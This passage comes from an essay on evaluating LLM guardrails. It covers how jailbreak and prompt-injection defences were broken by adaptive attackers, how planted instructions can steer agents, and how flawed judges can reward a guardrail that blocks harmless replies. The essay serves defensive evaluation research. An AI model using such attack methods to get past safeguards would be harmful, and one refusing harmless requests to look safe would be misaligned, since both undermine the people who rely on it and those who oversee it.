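| jayavibhav | 10,000 | 94.5% | 69.1% |
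| qualifire | 5,000 | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 4,000 | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | 2,060 | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 116 | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron set consists of ordinary business emails, all benign, so the classifier's errors on it are all false positives. The classifier flagged about one in six of these emails, which came from an unfamiliar source. A company that read only the first accuracy figure would expect it to flag fewer than one in 100.

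The deepset figure for a familiar source comes from 116 prompts and has a margin of about seven points either way, so the small fall on that set could easily be zero or ten points. The other test sets are large enough that chance can't explain falls of 17 points or more. But the relevant sample size for predicting how the classifier would do on a new source is 17 datasets, not 105,000 prompts. Held-out accuracy ranged from 43% on one set to almost 100% on another. Fomin's narrow interval for the pooled AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, applies to more prompts from these same sources and is of little use for predicting performance on a new one.

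The classifier probably learned, in part, which dataset a prompt came from. A second classifier, trained only to name the dataset, was right 96.6% of the time, so that information was available to the first. But Fomin does not say that this caused the fall. Removing 14 features that seemed to act as dataset markers changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated for them. The single-label datasets don't fully explain the fall either, since it was 12.5 points on five mixed datasets. The best of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried recovered 0.7 points.

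The random forest described earlier showed the same pattern. A reviewer who sees only a cross-validated score should therefore expect worse results on other datasets, but cannot tell how much worse.

Holding out each dataset in turn means training the classifier once per dataset. That takes minutes for a simple classifier but could take too much compute for a guardrail built by retraining a large model, in which case holding out two or three datasets is still far better than holding out none. If two datasets use the same attack templates, holding out only one of them tests very little. The PromptShield benchmark described earlier has this weakness to some degree.

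### Writing new prompts

Researchers who test somebody else's guardrail can't retrain it, and often don't know what its training data contained. They can instead write prompts that nobody could have trained on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

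With 145 prompts the margin of error is about eight points, so chance can't account for a fall of 57. The makeup of the two sets might, because accuracy mixes detection with false positives. Only 10 of the new prompts are benign, compared with about 500 of the public ones. (The paper isn't entirely clear on this, since the rows of its dataset table add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total.)

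The published rates imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, depending on how many of the ten benign prompts it classified correctly. So the guardrail was indeed much worse at detecting harmful prompts in the new set.

The fall is less clear evidence of how the guardrail performs in use. The new prompts frame their requests as business, research or security work, and the paper acknowledges that they may favour attack styles the author expected to succeed. One prompt that the paper presents as hard to detect asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. An honest user could easily ask that, and many people would say a guardrail should allow it. Some of the fall may therefore come from disagreement about how to label prompts.

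Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, and ranks them by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. This ranking can mislead, because a guardrail that starts with low accuracy has less to lose. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, the least of any model listed, while Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B lost 37.9. But they did about equally well on the new prompts, getting 72 and 68 out of 145 right, and the second model was far better on the public prompts (84.8% against 56.2%). The score on new prompts is more useful than the drop, but like any other score it needs a baseline. A filter that blocked everything would get 135 of these 145 prompts right, or 93%, and no guardrail in the comparison got much more than half.

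### Contamination

Young says that some guardrails may have been trained on the public test prompts (known as contamination or data leakage), but that the results can't prove it. Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by training a model on three datasets to find vulnerable code, then training it again with some of the test examples mixed into the training data. F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11 when they leaked a fifth of the test set, and it kept rising almost in proportion as they leaked more.

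That is more than enough to change the ranking in a table of guardrails, since the lead that the second CourtGuard paper called state of the art was 0.01. But the figure comes from code analysis and shouldn't be applied unadjusted to guardrails. Leaked answers help mainly with the leaked items. If a classifier would have got half of those right anyway, leaking a fifth of the test adds about 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to its accuracy. A guardrail that would have got 90% of them right can gain only about 0.02.

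By the same reasoning, memorisation could explain all of Qwen3Guard's fall only if the model had memorised answers to about 85% of the harmful public prompts. That is possible, because a developer can train on an entire public collection. But the new prompts also differ greatly in style from the public ones, which would produce a fall even without leakage.

Authors can reduce the doubt with little effort. Evertz and colleagues recommend test data from after the model's training cutoff. When a dataset includes data from before and after the cutoff, authors can compare results on the two parts. Authors who train their own guardrail can also search for near-copies between the training and test sets and report how many they found. For a commercial model with undisclosed training data, they can at least give the dates and say that leakage is possible.

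### How adaptive testing became the norm

A guardrail could pass all of these tests and still fail against someone who sets out to beat it. Fomin says that testing on held-out datasets measures how well a classifier handles different text, and that a classifier that scores well may still be easy to evade on purpose.

Researchers who worked on image classifiers reached this view before LLM guardrails existed. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Many papers proposed defences, and other researchers soon broke most of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven defences, asked authors to state a realistic threat model, meaning the conditions under which the defence is supposed to hold. It argued that the threat model should at least assume that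 the attacker knows how the model was built and trained, and can query it.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give authors and reviewers detailed advice on testing defences. They define a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one, nobody can tell what would refute the defence. Evaluations should normally assume the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a password, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by sending queries. A guardrail's list of forbidden phrases probably doesn't qualify, since anyone can probe it one phrase at a time.

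Carlini and colleagues argue for adaptive attacks because robustness is a negative goal, meaning that it requires that no attack works. Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a test with a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker looks for that input deliberately. They therefore call success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". They also report that a team that had earlier considered an attacker unaware of the defence regretted not making clear how weak that test was, and asked others to stop citing its paper as support.

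Adaptive evaluation became the norm, but it proved difficult to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, even though each had come with an attempt at adaptive evaluation. No single strategy worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and that researchers have to tailor them to each defence.

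Five years later the same thing happened with LLMs. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

Only four of the twelve defences are stand-alone detectors, and the researchers chose the defences rather than sampling them, so the result isn't a failure rate for guardrails in general. The attackers were unusually capable, with several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they spent considerable resources. In the automated tests of detectors, they could see the detector's confidence score, which a deployed service might hide. Still, the defences' own papers contained no warning of results like these. A near-zero success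 rate on a fixed list of attacks is therefore very weak evidence of how a defence would perform against a determined attacker.

### What an adaptive evaluation has to state

"We also tested adaptive attacks" is an unquantified claim like any other. It could refer to an afternoon's work by the person who built the guardrail or to months of work by outsiders. Suppose the authors of the invented middleware paper decide to run such a test. They would need to report something like this:

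| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Goal | A reply that gives usable help with any of 50 listed requests |
| Knowledge | Attackers had read a full description of the middleware, including its threshold |
| Access | They could send messages and read replies, but couldn't see the guardrail's score |
| Attempts | Up to 100 messages per request |
| Budget | 40 hours of each person's time and $500 of model calls |
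| Who attacked | Two engineers who had not worked on the middleware |
| Stopping rule | The first reply that the judge accepted as harmful, or 100 messages |

If the attackers succeeded on 9 of the 50 requests, readers would then know how to interpret that result. The same attackers should try the model without the middleware under the same limits, because otherwise readers couldn't tell how much the middleware slowed them down.

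Being this specific also helps authors, because Carlini and colleagues hold critics to the stated threat model too. If a paper claims to stop outsiders who can only send messages, someone who gets past the guardrail by altering its files has found something worth knowing but hasn't refuted the claim.

The number of attempts an attacker gets is probably the most important detail that papers leave out. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for its model Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker in coding environments. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. All three figures are accurate, but a reader shown only the first would think the model much safer than a reader shown only the last.

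Readers can't calculate the success rate for repeated attempts from the rate for a single attempt, so authors have to measure success at several numbers of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured rates are lower, presumably because some targets are much harder than others and repeated attempts on those rarely help.

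The number of attempts an attack needs is a different measure from the computing time it takes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that a defence isn't more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That is clearly right if the attacker has a copy of the system and can work in private. On a hosted service, each attempt passes through the operator's own software, and the operator can close an account after enough suspicious messages. A guardrail that takes 500 attempts to beat may be much better there than one that takes five. A paper that relies on this difference should report how many failed attempts lead to a ban and how easily a banned attacker can open another account.

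Results also depend on who attacks. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that an automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants together succeeded in all of them. A paper that used only the automated attack would have reported nearly a third of those cases as secure. The human figure pools many people's efforts, so one person alone might not have succeeded in every case. A guardrail's developers know its weak points best but have the least incentive to find them, so a test by outsiders who have read the full design is more convincing.

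Stopping rules can change the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that when a judge's verdict ends the search, the judge also determines which replies exist to be assessed later. They ask authors to keep every attempt in order, including failed calls and retries. Without a rule fixed in advance, a team could also keep searching until the results are good.

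### Why attack success rates from different papers rarely compare

If one guardrail paper reports an attack success rate of 4% and another reports 12%, the first guardrail is not necessarily better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken ranking guardrails this way to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the two numbers measure different things. What an attack success rate measures, they say, depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the test is meant to represent, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

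The number of attempts can distort a comparison, as in the earlier example of 392 tries against one, and Nguyen and colleagues saw a ranking reverse when they changed it. They ran two jailbreak methods against Vicuna-7B on the same 50 requests with the same judge. In one published version, the first method got one reply per request and the second got up to 25, and the success rates were 32% and 64%. In the other, each method got at most five replies, and the rates were 66% and 16%. They had also changed how the second method searches, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal, and they make no claim of statistical significance.

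Repeating a request can produce a harmful answer that looks like the result of an attack. Llama 2-7B gave no harmful answers when asked the 50 requests once each in plain words. When the researchers asked each request 100 times, unchanged, the same judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them. One of the researchers read the replies and put the figure at about 42%. If a paper gives an attacker 100 tries against the guarded system, it should also allow 100 tries against the bare model and 100 tries with the unmodified requests.

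Papers also use different test prompts, which can change scores a lot. In Young's results, the same guardrail scored 91% on one set and 34% on another. An average score on blunt requests doesn't estimate the same thing as an average score on disguised ones.

Attacks can succeed more often on one version of a model than on another. An earlier section described differences between dated versions of commercial models. Open models also vary, because people often run them in compressed form, with each internal number stored in fewer bits. Evertz and colleagues made 1,000 attack attempts on each of several versions of CodeLlama-7B. At four bits, attacks succeeded 15% of the time on one distributor's version and 58% on another's. Without compression, the rates were 18% and 19%. A paper that says only "we used CodeLlama-7B" leaves out which version it tested, a choice that can almost quadruple the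 attack success rate.

Judges also differ, which can matter as much as everything above. So in most cases, a reviewer shouldn't accept a table that compares the authors' own attack success rate with rates copied from other papers. The authors should rerun the rival guardrails under their own conditions. If they can't, the change each paper reports between its unguarded and guarded systems is a somewhat better guide than the final rate, though it still depends on how often the model refuses without the guardrail.

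### Cost, incompleteness and risk

Whether a paper needs an adaptive test should depend on what it claims. A claim that the system withstands attackers needs one, but a claim that "the classifier detects 90% of attacks from two unfamiliar datasets" doesn't. Small teams may object that they don't have the resources for adaptive testing, and Tramèr and colleagues partly support them, since such testing can't be automated and takes skilled people's time. Nasr and colleagues advise academics who propose a defence to spend some time trying to break it by hand, and to release it in a form that others can easily attack. Even a few days of honest effort, reported with the details in the table above, is much better than no adaptive testing.

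A second complaint, which is correct, is that no adaptive test is ever complete. The thirteen defences broken in 2020 despite their authors' adaptive tests are good evidence of this. One successful attack refutes a claim, but a failed attack supports it only to the extent that the attacker was capable and tried hard. A paper should therefore limit its conclusion to what the test showed. "Two engineers with full knowledge of the design succeeded on 9 of 50 requests in 40 hours" is a safer conclusion than "Our middleware resists adaptive attacks", because it will still be true if someone later finds a better attack.

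The risk of helping attackers can justify withholding attack prompts, but it is no reason to leave out the number of attempts, the hours spent or the stopping rule, since an attacker learns nothing useful from those. Young withheld the templates of the most effective prompts and notified organisations that use the guardrails. Nasr and colleagues thought that hiding their methods would leave people relying on defences that don't work, and they contacted the providers whose models they used. Either choice is defensible. Authors who withhold their prompts can still report results by type of request and let other researchers see the prompts privately.

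Fixed attack sets are still useful. They take little effort to run and repeat, so developers can use them to check that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability. If a guardrail fails on well-known attacks, no further testing is needed to show that it is inadequate. Many real attackers also copy prompts they find online, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors have practical value against such unsophisticated attempts. Fixed sets also work well for measuring false positives, because ordinary users don't adapt their questions to defeat the guardrail.

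The invented paper's original test used a single public attack set, and nobody in it was trying to get past the guardrail. The test could support a modest claim about known attacks, as long as the authors say whether the guardrail was trained on prompts from that set.

### Defences that enforce fixed rules

Some newer defences for agents check each action the agent proposes against fixed rules instead of trying to recognise attacks. The rules apply whatever text has influenced the model. A rule might allow the agent to pay only accounts on the user's list. Narisetty and colleagues review several of these systems and find that the evidence for them comes mostly from fixed benchmarks, as it did for the defences that were later broken. For example, the Progent paper reports that checking tool calls against permission rules cut attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%.

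They then ran a small adaptive test on Progent, with the open model Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. Progent's developers had already run adaptive tests with a stronger model and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
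| Attack success, office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent blocked most attacks, but the test was easy. On Slack, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it may simply have been weak, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better in each setting, which raises the average attack success rate from 2.6% to 4.8%. The workspace tasks can't be used to judge Progent, because attacks never succeeded there even without it. Three repeated runs gave similar results, but they used the same eight user tasks per setting, so results on other tasks could differ. The agent also completed two-fifths fewer of its users' tasks. All four researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on the same approach, though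 they are open about most of these limits.

For this kind of defence, a reviewer can check part of the claim by reading the rules. If no rule allows a payment to an unlisted account, and every payment goes through the check, no attack can cause such a payment, however it is worded. That is a stronger assurance than any detection rate, but it holds only for what the rules cover. The paper therefore has to list the rules, say who or what writes them, and show that the agent cannot act without being checked. Progent by default has an LLM write and update its rules, which reintroduces a component that an attacker might influence.

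Adaptive testing is still necessary, but the attacker has to do damage with actions that the rules permit, rather than disguise an attack as harmless text. For example, an agent that may email anyone in the company can still send a colleague the wrong file. The attacker might also get the system to treat untrusted text as the user's own, perhaps because the user pasted it in. CaMeL, another system of this type, could leak private information indirectly even while its rules held, as its developers showed.

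Authors should also report how many tasks the agent still completes and how often it stops to ask the user for approval. Rules about actions don't prevent harm that consists only of text. If a planted instruction makes the agent write a misleading summary of a contract, the agent has taken no forbidden action, so a benchmark that counts only such actions will record the attack as unsuccessful.

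## Labels and judges: who decides that an output was harmful

People who labelled a dataset usually decide whether a prompt was harmful, and so whether a guardrail gets credit for catching it. A language model acting as a judge usually classifies the reply as harmful or harmless, which determines whether an attack counts as a success. Both the labellers and the judge make mistakes, and both may use a different definition of harm from the guardrail's.

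### Labels that combine several questions

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) made an early case against relying on one overall score. Researchers usually tested hate-speech detectors by their accuracy or F1 on held-out data, which doesn't show what kinds of text a detector gets wrong. These scores can also overstate performance on new text, because hate-speech datasets have systematic gaps and biases. Röttger and colleagues instead listed 29 behaviours, based on earlier research and interviews with civil-society groups, and wrote test cases for each. A test case might be a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. The tests exposed serious weaknesses in strong research models and two commercial ones.

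Many moderation datasets give each text a single label that combines several criteria. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) separates three of them: offensive wording, harmful intent, and instructions that a reader could act on. A question about how to kill a person and get away with it shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, so it breaks a rule about intent but not one about instructions.

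They then asked four LLMs to apply one criterion at a time. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, GPT-5.2 matched the dataset's combined labels 91% of the time. But on texts where the intent and instruction criteria called for different answers, it got both answers right only 17% of the time, and the other three models did worse. A high score on combined labels is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail can enforce a single rule, such as a ban on instructions for making weapons.

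The labels for the separate criteria are approximate too. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. Five people with a research background in language processing checked 200 of the texts, and their majority view matched the labels 82% of the time for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions.

### Annotators who disagree

Those five people also disagreed with each other. On average, two of them agreed 70% of the time on wording, 71% on intent and 83% on instructions. The researchers deliberately chose many hard cases, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But guardrail papers also test hard cases. When careful people disagree this often, a lead of one or two points may only mean that a guardrail's outputs match these annotators' habits more closely.

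Zhang, Peng and Loftin cite earlier research in which annotators' judgements varied with who they were, how the task was framed and how they understood the labels. The same person may answer "Is this offensive?" and "Does this break rule 4?" differently about the same text. A paper therefore needs to report who labelled the data, what question they answered and how often they agreed.

Authors sometimes conclude that the labels are wrong and their guardrail is right. Suleymanov and colleagues built CourtGuard, a guardrail that cites written policies, and they list replies that it flagged but a dataset labels safe. One recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes, and many people would also call that harmful. But if authors recheck only the items where the guardrail and the label disagree, every label they change will raise the guardrail's score. A fair audit also rechecks items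 where the two agree, and the people doing it shouldn't see the guardrail's verdict.

### One guardrail under two policies

Even if annotators agreed perfectly, their labels would only be correct for the policy they were applying. Suppose a pharmacy tests a guardrail for its chat assistant on 200 prompts. Policy A bans all advice about doses. Policy B allows dosing advice and bans only answers that help someone hurt a person.

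| Prompts | Number | Flagged | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 100 | 2 | allowed | allowed |
| Questions about the largest safe dose of a medicine | 60 | 45 | banned | allowed |
| Requests for help poisoning someone | 40 | 38 | banned | banned |

The guardrail made the same 200 decisions under both policies. Under policy A, it wrongly flagged 2 of 100 allowed prompts, a false-positive rate of 2%, and detected 83 of 100 banned ones. Under policy B, it wrongly flagged 47 of 160 allowed prompts, or 29%, and detected 38 of 40 banned ones, or 95%. A pharmacy with policy B that read only the policy A result would expect far fewer complaints than it would get.

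Real guardrails also do badly under policies they weren't built for. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky according to its own rules. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model that Meta built it from. Both scores are rough because only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules. Giving Llama Guard the full policy didn't close the gap. For the general models, adding the detailed rules to the prompt roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%.

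People can also read the same policy differently. Majumdar and colleagues reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own moderation service had labelled as violations and judged about 16% of them acceptable.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested image guardrails by pairing the same image with different written policies, so that the right answer changed with the policy. GuardReasoner-VL-3B had an average F1 of 59%, but it gave the right answer on both sides of a policy change only about 3% of the time. A filter that flagged everything would have a higher F1, about 67%, because about half of the cases call for a block. The best general model tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, got both sides right about half the time.

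A guardrail has an advantage when its prompt contains the taxonomy that annotators used to label the test set. Suleymanov and colleagues give this as the reason that GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a rival to their own CourtGuard, did so well on their human-checked test. The rival's prompt follows the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium, and their annotators labelled the replies by the same categories. But CourtGuard had this advantage as well, because it looks up the MLCommons policy before classifying a reply.

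Several of the other baselines had no written policy. The model GPT-OSS-20B was 79% accurate when asked to reason about each reply without a policy, and 92% accurate inside CourtGuard. We can't tell from these two figures how much of the gain came from CourtGuard's debate and how much from having the annotators' rulebook. A fairer comparison would give the same policy text to every system that can accept one. The advantage is legitimate if the buyer also uses the MLCommons policy, but otherwise the score is probably too high.

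### Judges that report too much harm

Researchers usually can't read thousands of replies, so they ask an LLM to judge them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with people on the kind of text that attacks produce. The researchers gave four open models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, both unaltered and with four attack methods. A first judge, StrongREJECT, scored the replies, and people then rated 6,642 of those it had marked as harmful, on a scale from outright refusal to full compliance. They rated the model's willingness to help, so a reply with useless instructions could still count as harmful.

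The raters considered only 1,437 of these replies harmful, which is 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages, printing 78% for the harmful replies and 22% for the 5,205 harmless ones.) The researchers then ran four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful. The paper gives two figures for their average accuracy, 53% and 57%, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the reply. On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on those from a larger Gemma model.

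These results don't show that LLM judges perform near chance in general, because the researchers labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. That sample left out nearly all the plain refusals, which most judges get right, and included many replies that StrongREJECT had misjudged. It also can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

The results are more worrying for attacks that make many attempts. One of the four methods, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and its errors are independent. Over 1,000 attempts on a model that never gives a harmful reply, the judge would have a 63% chance of reporting at least one success. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's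 precision.

Zhang and colleagues, whose test with lookalike letters showed that refusing everything can look like safety, found a more basic fault in a judge they had used. The judge labeled each reply as a successful jailbreak or not. It labeled 61% to 70% of replies to benign prompts as successful jailbreaks, depending on the model, even though those prompts contained no attack. On harmful prompts, the attack success rate it gave was within one percentage point of the share of replies that weren't refusals. The judge was in effect detecting whether the model had answered, so they decided not to report any attack success rates. With a judge like this, a guardrail could lower its measured attack success rate by blocking harmless replies.

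### Judges that miss harm

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found errors in the opposite direction. She had eight LLM graders sort identical replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Compliance is the class that papers usually report as attack success. These are the counts from four of the graders for 900 replies by Gemma-3-12B to disguised harmful requests:

| Grader | Refusal | Evasion | Compliance | Gibberish |
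|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (the reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 |

The attack success rate is 0% using the first grader's labels and 20% using the last grader's. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference on 78% of replies, but a grader that labeled every reply a refusal would have agreed on 72%.

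Llama-3.1-8B labeled as evasive most of the replies that the reference labeled as compliant. The grading instructions described evasion as drifting into fiction, role-play or educational overviews, and several of the attacks are requests for harmful content in those forms. The small graders probably graded the replies on form rather than content, though Bin Safi hasn't tested this explanation directly.

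Her proposed check is to print how many replies each grader put in each class, which needs no human labels. If a grader reports 180 evasions and no compliance, someone should read the evasions. When several graders have scored the same replies, she also gives a rule for flagging suspicious counts:

1. Drop any grader that agrees with the reference no more often than a constant answer would.
2. For each class that makes up at least 10% of replies, find the second-highest count among the remaining graders.
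3. Flag any grader whose own count is a third of that or less.

The second-highest compliance count among the eight graders was 164. A third of that is about 55, so the rule flags Llama-3.1-8B (0), Gemma-2-9B (8) and another small model, Qwen3-8B (51).

The rule can't establish which grader is right. When people labelled a small sample of these replies, they found more compliance than the reference did (an estimated 28%, compared with 15%), so the reference figure may also be too low. The rule also doesn't apply when compliance is rare, as it should be behind a good guardrail. Authors can avoid this problem by running the check on replies from the undefended model.

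Small changes to the grading instructions can also change the results. Some replies answer the opposite of a harmful request, for instance by explaining how to protect card data when the user asked how to steal it. On another set of 900 replies, Bin Safi ruled after labelling that these were evasions, not refusals, which raised Claude's non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. Two further grading decisions brought the total rise to 16.3 points, while the compliance rate hardly moved. If a paper reports only whether the model refused, a ruling like this could change its result more than the guardrail does.

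A grader may also refuse to grade. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who tested seven stacked safeguards, found that their grader refused to score 240 of 8,003 replies. A second grader from a different developer scored all 240 and judged 167 of them harmful. If the researchers had counted the unscored replies as safe, they would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points for most of the defences. The effect would have been this large, even though only 3% of replies were unscored, because the refusals clustered where attacks succeeded. On the undefended model under the strongest attack, the grader refused to score 28 of 300 replies.

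Judges can also overcount refusals. Zhang and colleagues told their judge to count a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the request. When they gave it nothing but encoded text, it classified all 1,500 samples as refusals. A model that repeats an encoded request because it can't read it will therefore appear to have recognised the harm. Two annotators estimated that about half or more of the judge's "refusals" on encoded requests were echoes or irrelevant replies.

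### Checks a reviewer can ask for

None of these problems is visible in a bare attack success rate. A reviewer can ask for six things:

1. The written policy. The paper should give the exact text that the annotators, the judge and the guardrail each worked from. If the authors changed the grading instructions partway through, they should report how far the rates moved.
2. A human-labelled sample. Authors should draw it at random from the replies in their own test, with and without the guardrail, and include replies that the judge called safe. Labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict or know which system wrote the reply.
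3. Agreement by class. The paper should report the share of harmful replies that the judge caught and the share of harmless ones that it wrongly marked, with the counts behind both.
4. Judge error on known-benign outputs. Authors can run the judge on replies to ordinary questions and on the guardrail's fixed block message. Any "successful attack" there is a mistake, and finding it takes no labelling.
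5. A second judge. It should come from a different developer and score at least the replies that the first judge declined to grade.
6. No overlap between judge and guardrail. The judge shouldn't be the model that did the blocking, or a close relative of it.

The human-labelled sample doesn't have to be huge. In Alotaibi and Ahmed, one of the two authors labelled 618 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. By those labels, the grader caught 69% of the harmful replies, and 85% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Most of the sample was difficult for the grader, so it probably does better overall. The same author later relabelled 124 of the replies and gave the same label 93% of the time, which is a useful figure to report when there is only one annotator.

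A second judge can reveal problems, but its agreement doesn't prove that the first judge is right. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on some requests but still disagreed with the human raters. When all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining one was usually wrong too.

Overlap between the guardrail and the judge can make a result meaningless. If Llama Guard screens every reply and the same version, with the same settings, judges the replies that get through, the attack success rate will be zero, because Llama Guard has already blocked everything it would label harmful. This mistake is easy to make because two of the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard, are guardrail models. The final judge also shouldn't guide the search for attacks, because the search may then find text that the judge misclassifies. Alotaibi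 and Ahmed used an automated test to make sure that their final judge took no part in the search.

### Correcting a rate for judge error

With a human-labelled sample, readers can estimate the true attack success rate from the judge's rate. Let s be the share of harmful replies that the judge marks as harmful, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly marks. If the true attack success rate is θ, the judge will report

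p = sθ + f(1 − θ),

which rearranges to

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, together with a confidence interval.

Suppose a judge reports that 40% of attacks succeed without a guardrail and 12% with it. People have labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies from the test, and the judge marked 80 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones. So s is 0.80 and f is 0.05. The corrected rates are:

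- without the guardrail, (0.40 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 47%;
- with the guardrail, (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 9%.

The guardrail looks better after the correction. It lowers attack success by 37 points, where the judge's own figures showed 28.

The second figure is less certain than it looks, because 5 errors in 100 harmless replies are compatible with a true error rate from about 2% to 11%. As the error rate rises across that range, the corrected rate with the guardrail falls from about 13% to 1%. When a paper reports a low attack success rate, most of the replies are harmless, so the judge's false-positive rate matters most and authors need to label many harmless replies to estimate it precisely. If the attack success rate measured by the judge is lower than f, the formula gives a negative number, which means the true rate is indistinguishable from zero in the data.

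The correction also needs a reasonably good judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge does better than random guessing, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when s and f are close. A judge that is 57% accurate on a balanced set has s − f = 0.14. The correction divides by this difference, which multiplies any error in the judge's rate by about seven.

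A rate of zero needs particular caution. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges that monitor transaction agents, argues that without independent human labels, a judge's 0% doesn't limit what the true rate could be. Llama-3.1-8B's zero in 900 is an example.

### Do the errors cancel?

Authors who use the same judge for every system are partly right to argue that the comparison is fair because the judge's errors affect all systems equally. If s and f are the same for two systems, the difference between the judge's rates is (s − f) times the true difference. The judge will then rank the systems correctly, apart from chance, but understate the gap between them, as in the example above.

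Large gaps can also be credible even when the judge makes many errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that label noise can't explain the difference between 74% attack success with no safeguard and 3% with their guard model, but that the noise is large enough to matter for the finer comparisons among their other six safeguards.

However, s and f often differ between systems, because a guardrail changes which replies reach the judge. The attacks that get past the guardrail may be the best disguised, and the judge may miss the resulting harmful replies for the same reason. Suppose the judge in the example flags only 40% of harmful replies behind the guardrail, instead of 80%. The true rate with the guardrail is then (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05), or 20%, more than double the earlier estimate.

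A grader's abstentions can also skew a comparison when they fall mostly on one system. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader declined to judge 28 replies from the undefended model and none from the system with the guard model, which had already blocked nearly everything. Counting abstentions as safe would have lowered the undefended model's rate of harmful replies from 74% to 66% and left the guarded system's rate at 3%, so the guard model would have looked less useful than it was.

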